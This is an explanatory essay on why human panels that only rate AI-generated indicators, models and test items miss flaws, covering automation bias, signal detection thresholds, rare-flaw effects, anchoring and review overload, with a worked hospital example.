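# When a human panel only rates AI-generated indicators and models: how the review fails and how to design it better

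## What does it mean for a human panel only to rate what a machine produces?

A rating-only panel scores, accepts or rejects the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system but cannot add to that output, change it or test it. Researchers have used panels of roughly this kind to judge AI-generated health measurements, engineering models and psychological test questions. The arrangement is quick, and people judge the output before anyone uses it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the reviewers can recognise a bad proposal from what they are shown.

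An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for, or warns of, something that can't be measured directly. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, studied variation in sleep duration, recorded by a smartwatch, as an indicator of depression. A model is a formal account of how quantities depend on one another. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *little m*, work with models that have three parts: variables an operator can set, an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints that any solution must respect. In one of their examples, a tank receives a hot stream and a cold one. The operator sets the two flow rates, the objective is to keep the outflow near 60 kilograms a minute and the tank near 340 kelvin, and the constraints include the tank's energy balance and the limits of the valves.

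The generator is the AI system that produces the indicators or models. Each indicator or model it produces is a candidate until the panel accepts or rejects it.

Expert reviewers can do much more than rate. In *The assessment of psychometric properties of childbirth violence questionnaire in Iranian women*, twelve experts in midwifery, psychology and related fields commented on an ordinary questionnaire. The researchers reworded five items on the experts' advice, merged twelve overlapping ones and dropped two. If the panel had only rated the items, its review could have led only to the two deletions.

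Members of a panel that only rates cannot propose a missing candidate, so if the generator never produced the best warning sign, no scores can add it to the list. They also cannot edit candidates, so when one needs a single correction, they must either accept it with the flaw or reject it despite its merits. And because they cannot test anything, they can judge only from what they already know and what the people running the review chose to show them.

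### Rating panels in three studies

CoDaS, a system described by Kim and colleagues, searches data from wearable devices for biomarkers, which are bodily or behavioural measurements that indicate a state of health. It takes 6 to 8.5 hours per dataset. Expert reviewers estimated that the same work would take an average of 37 person-days by hand, so a research team might want to involve people only at the end.

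Fifteen experts in medicine, machine learning, bioinformatics and related fields judged full reports from CoDaS and three other AI systems, with the systems' names removed. Over 34 sessions they made 76 assessments. They scored each report from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including novelty, soundness and biological plausibility, and chose accept, minor revision, major revision or reject, as a journal referee would. CoDaS received 2 accepts, 8 minor revisions, 8 major revisions and 3 rejections. The experts could do more than give scores, since they could also flag errors and write comments, but they worked from the finished report. When Kim and colleagues asked the experts what they would need before treating AI-generated findings as publishable, 85% wanted validation on independent groups of people, 62% wanted the key findings confirmed on held-out data and 47% wanted a review of the code.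 The experts had no means of doing any of these things themselves during the review.

A second panel, of twelve clinicians, came closer to rating indicators one at a time. Each clinician saw 16 candidates and, as a control, one that CoDaS had rejected. The screen showed the measurement, the health outcome, the size of the association and what that size meant in everyday units, but no data on individual participants. The clinicians spent about 25 hours in total on 204 reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. The 16 candidates came from three datasets, although 59 candidates in two of those datasets alone had not been rejected. The clinicians had no way to call up the others.

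The sleep indicator shows what a panel loses when it cannot test. Eleven of the twelve clinicians rated its validity 4 or 5 out of 5. One rated it 1 because the depression questionnaire behind the result contains a question about sleep, so part of the association may come from measuring sleep twice. Kim and colleagues raise the same worry in their discussion. An obvious check is to score the questionnaire without its sleep question and recompute the association, but the clinician had no data to do this and could only enter a low rating and a reason. That rating lowered the panel's average from about 4.45 to 4.17, still one of the higher validity ratings in the study. The objection may turn out to matter little, but it raised a factual question that the panel could not settle by rating.

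Ye and colleagues used a smaller panel and a different kind of judgment. Their eight specialists were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, data science and control engineering. Two to four of them judged each of 20 textbook problems in industrial process control. For each problem, they saw the original description, a reference model that served as the correct answer, and three anonymous candidates in random order. The candidates came from the team's own system, little m, and the language models Qwen3 and DeepSeek. On overall quality, little m received 66% of the votes, DeepSeek 18% and Qwen3 16%.

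This kind of vote ranks the candidates against each other, so it would come out the same whether all three were good enough to use or none was. Nobody ran the models in a solver, the software that searches for a solution, so a model with contradictory constraints could in principle have won. However, these specialists had a correct answer to refer to, which a panel judging something new will not have.

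The oldest of the three studies, *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to write test items. Each item describes a social situation and offers four responses, two of which should count as signs of a trait such as self-consciousness. An item is a small indicator because the answer stands for something the tester cannot observe. Seven doctoral students in psychology rated 49 GPT-4 items mixed with 21 translated human-written ones. They had a definition of the trait and knew that the set contained both kinds. They judged whether the situation was necessary for revealing the trait (three grades), how many of the four responses were realistic, how many were scored correctly, and whether the item was suitable overall (yes or no).

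The researchers neither edited nor selected items during generation. In one item, GPT-4 awarded a point to three responses, although the design called for two. An editor could easily have fixed this, but the raters could only give the item a lower rating. The 2026 journal version of the study added a second panel of seven, which rated 200 items from ChatGPT-5 without being told where they came from.

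### From votes to a verdict

To turn the grades for necessity into a decision, Li and colleagues used the content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of raters and n is the number who chose the top grade, "necessary and useful". The ratio is 1 when everyone chooses that grade, 0 when half do and −1 when nobody does. As Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* points out, the ratio is only a linear rescaling of the number of votes for the top grade. A rater who picks the middle grade, "useful but not necessary", counts the same as one who finds the item useless.

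Li and colleagues took 0.71 as the minimum for a panel of seven, which means that six of the seven must approve. Five approvals give (5 − 3.5)/3.5 = 0.43, which fails, and six give (6 − 3.5)/3.5 = 0.714, which passes, where 3.5 is half the panel.

A minimum is meant to keep out items that would otherwise pass by luck. If seven raters each tossed a fair coin, six or more would approve in 8 of the 128 possible outcomes, about 6% of the time. The required value changes with the size of the panel. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* applied a minimum of 0.62 to ten experts. Eight approvals out of ten give only 0.60, so an item needs nine, which is a larger share than six out of seven even though 0.62 is lower than 0.71.

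All this measures agreement among the raters, which may not predict how an item performs when people take the test. Averages can also hide poorly rated items. Li and colleagues judged whole sets of items by their mean ratio, with 0.70 as the pass mark, and the 200 items from ChatGPT-5 passed with a mean of 0.71. But the standard deviation was 0.41, and since no item can score above 1, a spread that wide is possible only if some items received four votes or fewer.

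### A hospital with 200 candidates

None of these studies could measure how many bad candidates the panel let through, because nobody had a complete list of the bad ones. In an invented example, a hospital asks an AI system for signs that a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get worse. The system produces 200 candidate indicators, of which 160 are sound and 40 are flawed, though the hospital does not know which. Nine clinicians each rate every candidate from 1 (useless) to 9 (excellent), and the hospital keeps a candidate if its median rating is 7 or more. The median of nine ratings is the fifth-highest, so a candidate is kept if five clinicians rate it 7 or higher, whatever the other four think. At the pace of the clinicians in the CoDaS study, each of the nine would need about 24 hours to rate all 200 candidates.

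One of the flawed candidates is the number of blood lactate tests that staff ordered overnight. It predicts deterioration very well in old records because doctors order the test when they already suspect a patient is getting worse, so it adds almost nothing as an early warning.

Suppose that a rating of 6 or lower counts as a flag. Two proportions then describe each clinician's work. The catch rate is the share of the 40 flawed candidates that the clinician flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of the 160 sound ones that the clinician flags by mistake. Three of the nine might look like this:

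| Clinician | Flawed candidates flagged | Sound candidates flagged | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) | Flawed among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 12 of 140 |
| B | 16 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 24 of 176 |
| C | 12 of 40 | 48 of 160 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 | 28 of 140 |

Sensitivity and threshold come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty. In this model, every candidate raises some degree of suspicion in the clinician. The degrees of suspicion for sound candidates form a bell curve, and those for flawed candidates form another of the same width, centred at a higher level of suspicion. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A clinician who cannot tell flawed candidates from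 sound ones has a d′ of 0, because the curves coincide. The threshold, c, is the level of suspicion at which the clinician decides to flag a candidate, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A clinician with a higher c flags fewer candidates, both flawed and sound.

Both numbers follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. Then

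d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For clinician A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference, d′, is 1.37, and minus half their sum, c, is 0.16.

Clinicians A and B are almost equally good at telling flawed candidates from sound ones. B misses twice as many flaws because B wants stronger grounds before objecting. The hospital could change that by telling B to flag more readily, though B would then raise more false alarms. The same instruction would not help C, who flags 30% of flawed and sound candidates alike. A and C each approve 140 candidates, so a manager who looked only at approval counts would think they were equally strict. But one in five of the candidates C approves is flawed, the same proportion as in the original list.

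### Three ways for the lactate indicator to get through

Suppose the panel approves the lactate indicator with a median of 8. One explanation is that the clinicians did not check it, and that by the 150th candidate they were reading the title, seeing a strong correlation and writing 8. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without any check that could have led to a rejection. It drives sensitivity towards zero because ratings that don't depend on a candidate's merits cannot separate good candidates from bad ones.

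Or the reviewers did look, but the machine's answer influenced them. If the screen shows the generator's own score of 9 beside each candidate, a clinician with a vague doubt about the lactate tests may give a 7 when they would have given a 4 without seeing that score. Anchoring is the influence of a first value on a later judgment. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. A reviewer affected by either may still work hard and flag many candidates that the machine scored low, but will tend to miss the machine's high-confidence errors.

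The last possibility can occur even when reviewers take their time and see no machine score. Nine conscientious clinicians, each working alone, might all approve the indicator because none of them has worked with hospital records as data and learned to ask why a test was ordered. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to fall on the same candidates. Individual catch rates would not reveal this, because each clinician could miss 12 of the 40 flawed candidates whether the group's misses were scattered or identical. If all nine miss the same 12, all 12 pass the median rule.

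The three cases can produce the same ratings, all sevens, eights and nines, but they need different fixes. More time per candidate might fix the first, and hiding the generator's score might fix the second. In the third, the panel members all lack the same piece of knowledge, so they could still approve the lactate tests even with both changes.

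## Why do reviewers approve outputs that are wrong?

Even careful reviewers approve bad candidates. People tend to defer to a machine's suggestion, lose concentration on long and monotonous tasks, come to expect few flaws, and avoid whichever answer makes more work for them. The clinicians rating the hospital's 200 candidates could have all four tendencies at once.

### Deferring to the machine

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation before they studied it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A clinician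 makes an error of commission by approving the lactate indicator despite knowing that doctors order lactate tests for patients they already worry about. If the generator prints warnings beside some candidates but not this one, a clinician who takes the missing warning to mean that nothing is wrong with it makes an error of omission.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick observed both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect and others without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its recommendations even when other instruments contradicted them. Complacency is a closely related problem: people check a machine too little because it usually works. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded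 that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention, and that experts are as prone to them as novices.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

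Training people to question AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% for physicians with error-free advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

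That average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping physicians in the error-free group. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below it. The same review reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. A rating-only panel can't test the outputs, so its members probably defer a lot.

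Citing evidence for a wrong answer can make reviewers more likely to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians were much more willing to adopt correct recommendations, but they resisted only 35% of incorrect ones, compared with 92% without one. The comparison depends on which answers happened to have supporting citations, and the wrong answers that had them may also have been more plausible. Even so, any panel that reads candidates with a rationale attached may face the same risk, since a generator can supply a rationale for a bad indicator as easily as for a good one.

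### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task much like that of a rating panel. Each worker saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, with a statement above it giving one figure "according to the AI". The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the statements by hand, so they knew which were wrong, and they based the errors on the kinds language models had made with similar tables.

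Everyone checked the same ten tables. The researchers varied three things independently in a 2×2×2 design, giving eight groups. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, and others did not. Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

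How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the AI gave a figure from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject good answers. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion when seeing why it was correct required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

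The lactate indicator belongs with the errors that workers caught 31% of the time. Its numbers may all be right, but the flaw is in what they mean. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 40 flawed candidates had slips, such as a wrong digit, and 10 had conceptual flaws. At the workers' rates, a reviewer would catch about 28 of the 40. With 10 slips and 30 conceptual flaws, the same reviewer would catch 17 or 18. A panel's overall catch rate therefore means little without a description of the flaws. If a generator rarely makes slips, most of the flaws left for reviewers will be conceptual ones, which are harder to catch.

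These figures do not show how much of the failure came from deference to the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so workers might have misapplied the rules just as often on their own. The workers were recruited online and had no special training in emissions accounting, and specialists might have caught more of the conceptual errors.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The pattern held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, and the researchers describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, some other trait of sceptical people could explain the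 result. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who also tend to be favourable, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. A hospital that fills its panel with volunteers who are keen on the project runs the same risk.

Two of the three experimental changes had no meaningful effect. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and only a tenth of the workers could win it, or because they were already doing their best. Workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong were about as likely to accept the next wrong one as workers whose first three were all right. We can't tell whether the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment affected what the radiologists did later, because all of them saw those ten.

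### Attention over a long list

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves the human operator with two jobs that people do badly. The operator has to watch a system in which little happens, and must take over in a crisis with skills that have gone unused. The first job requires vigilance, the ability to keep noticing occasional signals over a long period, and vigilance tends to decline the longer a person watches.

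It is less clear how far this applies to a rating panel. Vigilance experiments typically use brief signals, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss them. In medical screening, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A candidate indicator also stays on the clinician's screen, so the clinician can overlook its flaw only by moving on too early. People who search for rare targets sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A clinician who has just rated 30 good candidates in a row might likewise settle on an 8 before reaching the part of the description that should raise doubts.

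Workers in the emissions experiment averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each later one. They may have grown careless or simply learned the task. Beck and colleagues could not check whether accuracy fell over time, because their software did not record the order of the later tables, and they warn that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show. The hospital's clinicians have 200 candidates to rate, which will take each of them about 24 hours. Fatigue seems likely over that long, though none of these experiments measured it in people rating AI-generated indicators.

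The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite a finding by Rastogi and others that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In their own experiment, the simple correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. Once they controlled for other characteristics, they found that workers who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct suggestions. More time per candidate would probably help the hospital's panel somewhat.

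### When flaws are rare

If flaws are rare enough, even a reviewer who never tires, distrusts machines and wants only to minimize mistakes will approve most of the flawed candidates.

The reason is that the best threshold depends on how common flaws are. Let p be the share of candidates that are flawed. To minimise total errors, the reviewer should flag a candidate whenever it is more likely to be flawed than sound. In the signal detection model, a candidate whose level of suspicion is x, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, is e^(d′x) times as likely to arise among flawed candidates as among sound ones. But there are (1 − p)/p sound candidates for every flawed one, so the evidence has to outweigh that ratio. Flagging is right when e^(d′x) is greater than (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

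c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The catch rate is then the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/2 − c, and the false alarm rate is the proportion below −d′/2 − c. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a list of 200 candidates, the results are as follows:

| Share flawed | Threshold (c) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flawed candidates approved | Sound candidates flagged | Total errors |
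|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 22.7 of 100 | 22.7 of 100 | 45.3 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 43% | 4.7% | 22.8 of 40 | 7.5 of 160 | 30.3 |
| 5% | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% | 8.9 of 10 | 0.6 of 190 | 9.5 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. As flaws become rarer, the reviewer seems to be doing better because total errors fall, but the catch rate drops from 77% to 11%. When 5% of the 200 candidates are flawed, the reviewer makes 9.5 errors on average, compared with 10 for someone who approves the whole list unread.

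A better generator may therefore help the hospital less than it expects. If the generator cuts flawed candidates from 100 to 40, this reviewer still approves about 23 of them, because the higher threshold cancels out the improvement. A smaller share of the approved list is flawed, though, because the list also contains far more sound candidates.

Clinician B from the hospital example used almost exactly the threshold that minimises mistakes, despite catching 40% of the flaws and looking too lenient. When a fifth of the candidates are flawed, the formula gives a threshold of 1.0 for someone with B's sensitivity of 1.39. B's actual threshold was 0.95.

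The problem is that this aim treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed flaw does k times as much harm, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes (1 − p)/(kp). With 20% of candidates flawed and k equal to 4, the ratio is 1 and the threshold returns to 0. The reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 would then catch 77% of the flaws, or 31 of the 40 instead of 17, but would also flag 36 sound candidates instead of 7 or 8. The hospital has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile and tell its clinicians, or each of them will guess separately.

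People do raise their thresholds when targets are rare. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that began this line of research, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The formula would give a larger increase. If these observers made false alarms as often as misses at 50% prevalence, their threshold was 0 and their sensitivity was about 2.95. Someone with that sensitivity who wanted only to minimise errors would miss about 53% of targets at 1% prevalence. In other experiments with untrained observers, misses have reached 40% or more when targets appeared on a tenth of the trials or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

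Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets on 1 to 30% of trials and one with targets on 40 to 60%. On average, observers' thresholds for reporting a target were 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably different between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller than 1.8, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which is often a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

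These results may not carry over fully to a panel, because the shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. From this feedback, they also learned that most trials contained no target. The hospital's clinicians get no such feedback, so they may not realise how rare flaws are, and their thresholds may rise less. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead start to count borderline items as belonging to a category as it becomes rarer. A panel that did the same would flag more and more harmless candidates as the generator improved. But a manager who tells the clinicians that 95% of the generator's output is sound gives them the expectation that flaws are rare, which raises thresholds.

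The same reasoning limits the finding about sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. When most suggestions are wrong, the formula gives a threshold below 0, which favours reviewers who object readily. On a list with few flaws, a sceptical panel would probably still catch more of them, but its false alarms could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

### When a rejection makes extra work

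Beck and colleagues' third change was to make workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers had predicted, workers then rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of both the wrong ones and the correct ones.

Yet accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), though it did not differ in the regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and the other conditions. The abstract of the journal version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *Harvard Data Science Review*) also reports that the step led to fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but it omits the accuracy figures. Workers given the extra step seem to have judged the tables about as well as the others but to have wanted stronger grounds for objecting, so they accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. Part of the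 small gain in accuracy could be luck, because 79% of workers wrongly rejected the correct suggestion about purchased electricity, and anything that discouraged objections would have improved accuracy on that item.

A change that doesn't affect accuracy can still do harm when missed flaws matter more than false alarms. Many review forms require a written reason for a low score but not for a high one, so every objection takes a few minutes of typing. If the hospital's form worked this way, a clinician with a vague doubt about the lactate tests could avoid the typing by entering a 7. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the suggestions and another should correct the rejected ones. The hospital could also ask for a one-sentence explanation of every rating, so that approving takes as much work as objecting.

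### More output than people can review

The experiments so far gave each person a fixed amount to check. In practice, an AI system can produce more candidates whenever someone asks, while the number of qualified reviewers grows much more slowly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but there were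 only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the number without one roughly quadrupled. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. A typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if people had time for a fixed number of thorough reviews and simply approved the rest.

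A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, so a lack of comments doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The data also don't suggest that reviewers were more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the new target and were no less likely to get a human review. Volume explains the decline at this company better than trust does. Across the whole period, the slowest reviews with comments also took longer than before the surge, so the company kept up by having work bypass its human reviewers.

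He et al. describe the company's merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. A reader could take these figures as proof that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

The merge rate cannot support that conclusion, because it mostly measures how often reviewers approve. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would stay high or rise. In the hospital example, clinicians A and C each approved 140 candidates, but one of them could not tell good candidates from bad ones at all.

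Reverts are better evidence, since they come after the decision and depend on how the code behaves in use. He and colleagues also checked for repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once the researchers had compared these with other changes. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they reveal little about slower damage. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Rapid growth in new pull requests also lowers the share that are reverts, and neither measure would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues make most of these points themselves, and they studied only one company, without comparing it to a similar one that had kept up its human reviews.

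The hospital would have even less evidence of a problem. Broken software often fails visibly, but the lactate indicator would keep raising alarms about patients whose doctors were already worried. Many of those patients would get worse, so the indicator would seem to work.

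## Does it matter whether reviewers see the machine's answer first?

Reviewers who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to end up closer to it. People who have already committed to a judgment tend to keep it, so they are less likely to adopt the machine's errors but also less likely to accept its corrections. A panel that mainly wants to catch the machine's errors may therefore need a different procedure from one that wants to be right as often as possible.

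### Measuring the pull of an answer

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. People's estimates moved towards the number on the wheel even though it had nothing to do with the question, an effect known as anchoring.

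A generator's score does carry information, so a clinician who moves towards it may be doing something sensible. Researchers therefore need to know how far people move as well as whether they were right to move. They measure the distance with a judge–advisor experiment, in which a person makes a judgment, sees some advice and then judges again. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the person closes:

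weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a clinician rates the lactate indicator 4, sees the generator's score of 9 and changes the rating to 6. The weight is (6 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.4, so the clinician moved 40% of the way to the generator's score. A weight of 0 means the clinician did not change the rating, 1 means the clinician adopted the generator's score, and a negative weight means the clinician moved away from it.

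*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that it is generally reasonable to move about halfway from one's own estimate toward advice that is well meant and independent of one's own view. People typically move only about 30% of the way, but in one study the paper cites, general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

No single weight is right for every candidate. Moving 40% of the way is too much for the lactate indicator, because the generator's 9 is wrong, and too little for a good candidate that the clinician has misjudged. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

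The formula divides by zero if the initial rating equals the advice, and it can't be used if nobody recorded an initial rating. Suppose the hospital's form always displays the generator's 9 and a clinician enters a 7. The weight is 0 if the clinician would have given a 7 anyway, 0.5 if they would have given a 5, and 0.71 if they would have given a 2, but the form shows the same 7 in all three cases. The hospital could ask another group to rate the candidates without the score and compare the averages, but that would not reveal which clinicians the score had influenced.

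The hospital also can't measure the score's influence by counting how often people agree with it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a randomised trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but analyses of the trial reported a null result. The judges may have agreed with the tool mostly when they would have made the same decision anyway.

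Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without an AI prediction and then, two weeks later, with one on the screen. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 when the experts had no time limit and 0.48 when they had ten seconds per image.

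No group repeated the task without the AI, so part of this apparent pull may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert whose first estimate was far off by chance would probably get closer to the truth on a second attempt, and so closer to any accurate prediction. But Rosbach and colleagues still found a weaker pull when the AI's predictions were poor, which inconsistency alone would not easily explain.

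Some judgments got worse even though the average error fell. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, so it matters whether an estimate is above or below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. The hospital also uses a threshold, keeping candidates with a median rating of 7 or more. Showing reviewers the generator's score might make the average rating more accurate but still raise some flawed candidates' ratings enough for the hospital to keep them.

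### Before or after the evidence

A weight of advice shows that people moved toward the advice, but not whether they would have moved less if they had seen it later. Researchers have to vary when people see the advice to find that out.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether order matters in *First Impressions*, a preregistered experiment with 278 online participants. Each participant read Amazon's descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Some then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, while others saw the reviews first. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every step. The researchers had edited the summaries so that each product had a favourable and an unfavourable version covering the same points. Each participant saw all four combinations of favourable or unfavourable summaries and reviews, one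 for each product.

In the researchers' regression, a summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points if it came before the reviews and 0.4 points if it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

These figures describe the change immediately after each source appeared, not how much of the summary's influence remained at the end. Reviews that came second and contradicted the summary moved people strongly, so they may have undone much of its effect. If so, an early machine answer would do most harm to people who never reach the evidence, such as a clinician who sees a score of 9, skims the rationale and enters an 8. However, these results come from shoppers choosing a gift for an imaginary friend, and the size of the effect may not carry over to clinicians.

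People also misjudged what had influenced them. Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. If the hospital asked its clinicians whether the generator's score had affected them, they would probably underestimate its effect.

One remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they can accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one of their designs, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In others, they had to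 wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

With 200 candidates to rate, a clinician who dislikes the extra step might enter a 5 every time just to reveal the generator's score. The hospital would then have an initial rating for every candidate, but a weight of advice calculated from those ratings would be meaningless. Clinicians would have more reason to take the first rating seriously if the hospital locked it and counted it in the final result.

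### When the list itself is the anchor

Even when the generator's score is hidden, the clinicians know that a machine proposed each candidate, and the list as a whole may shape their idea of what a warning sign looks like.

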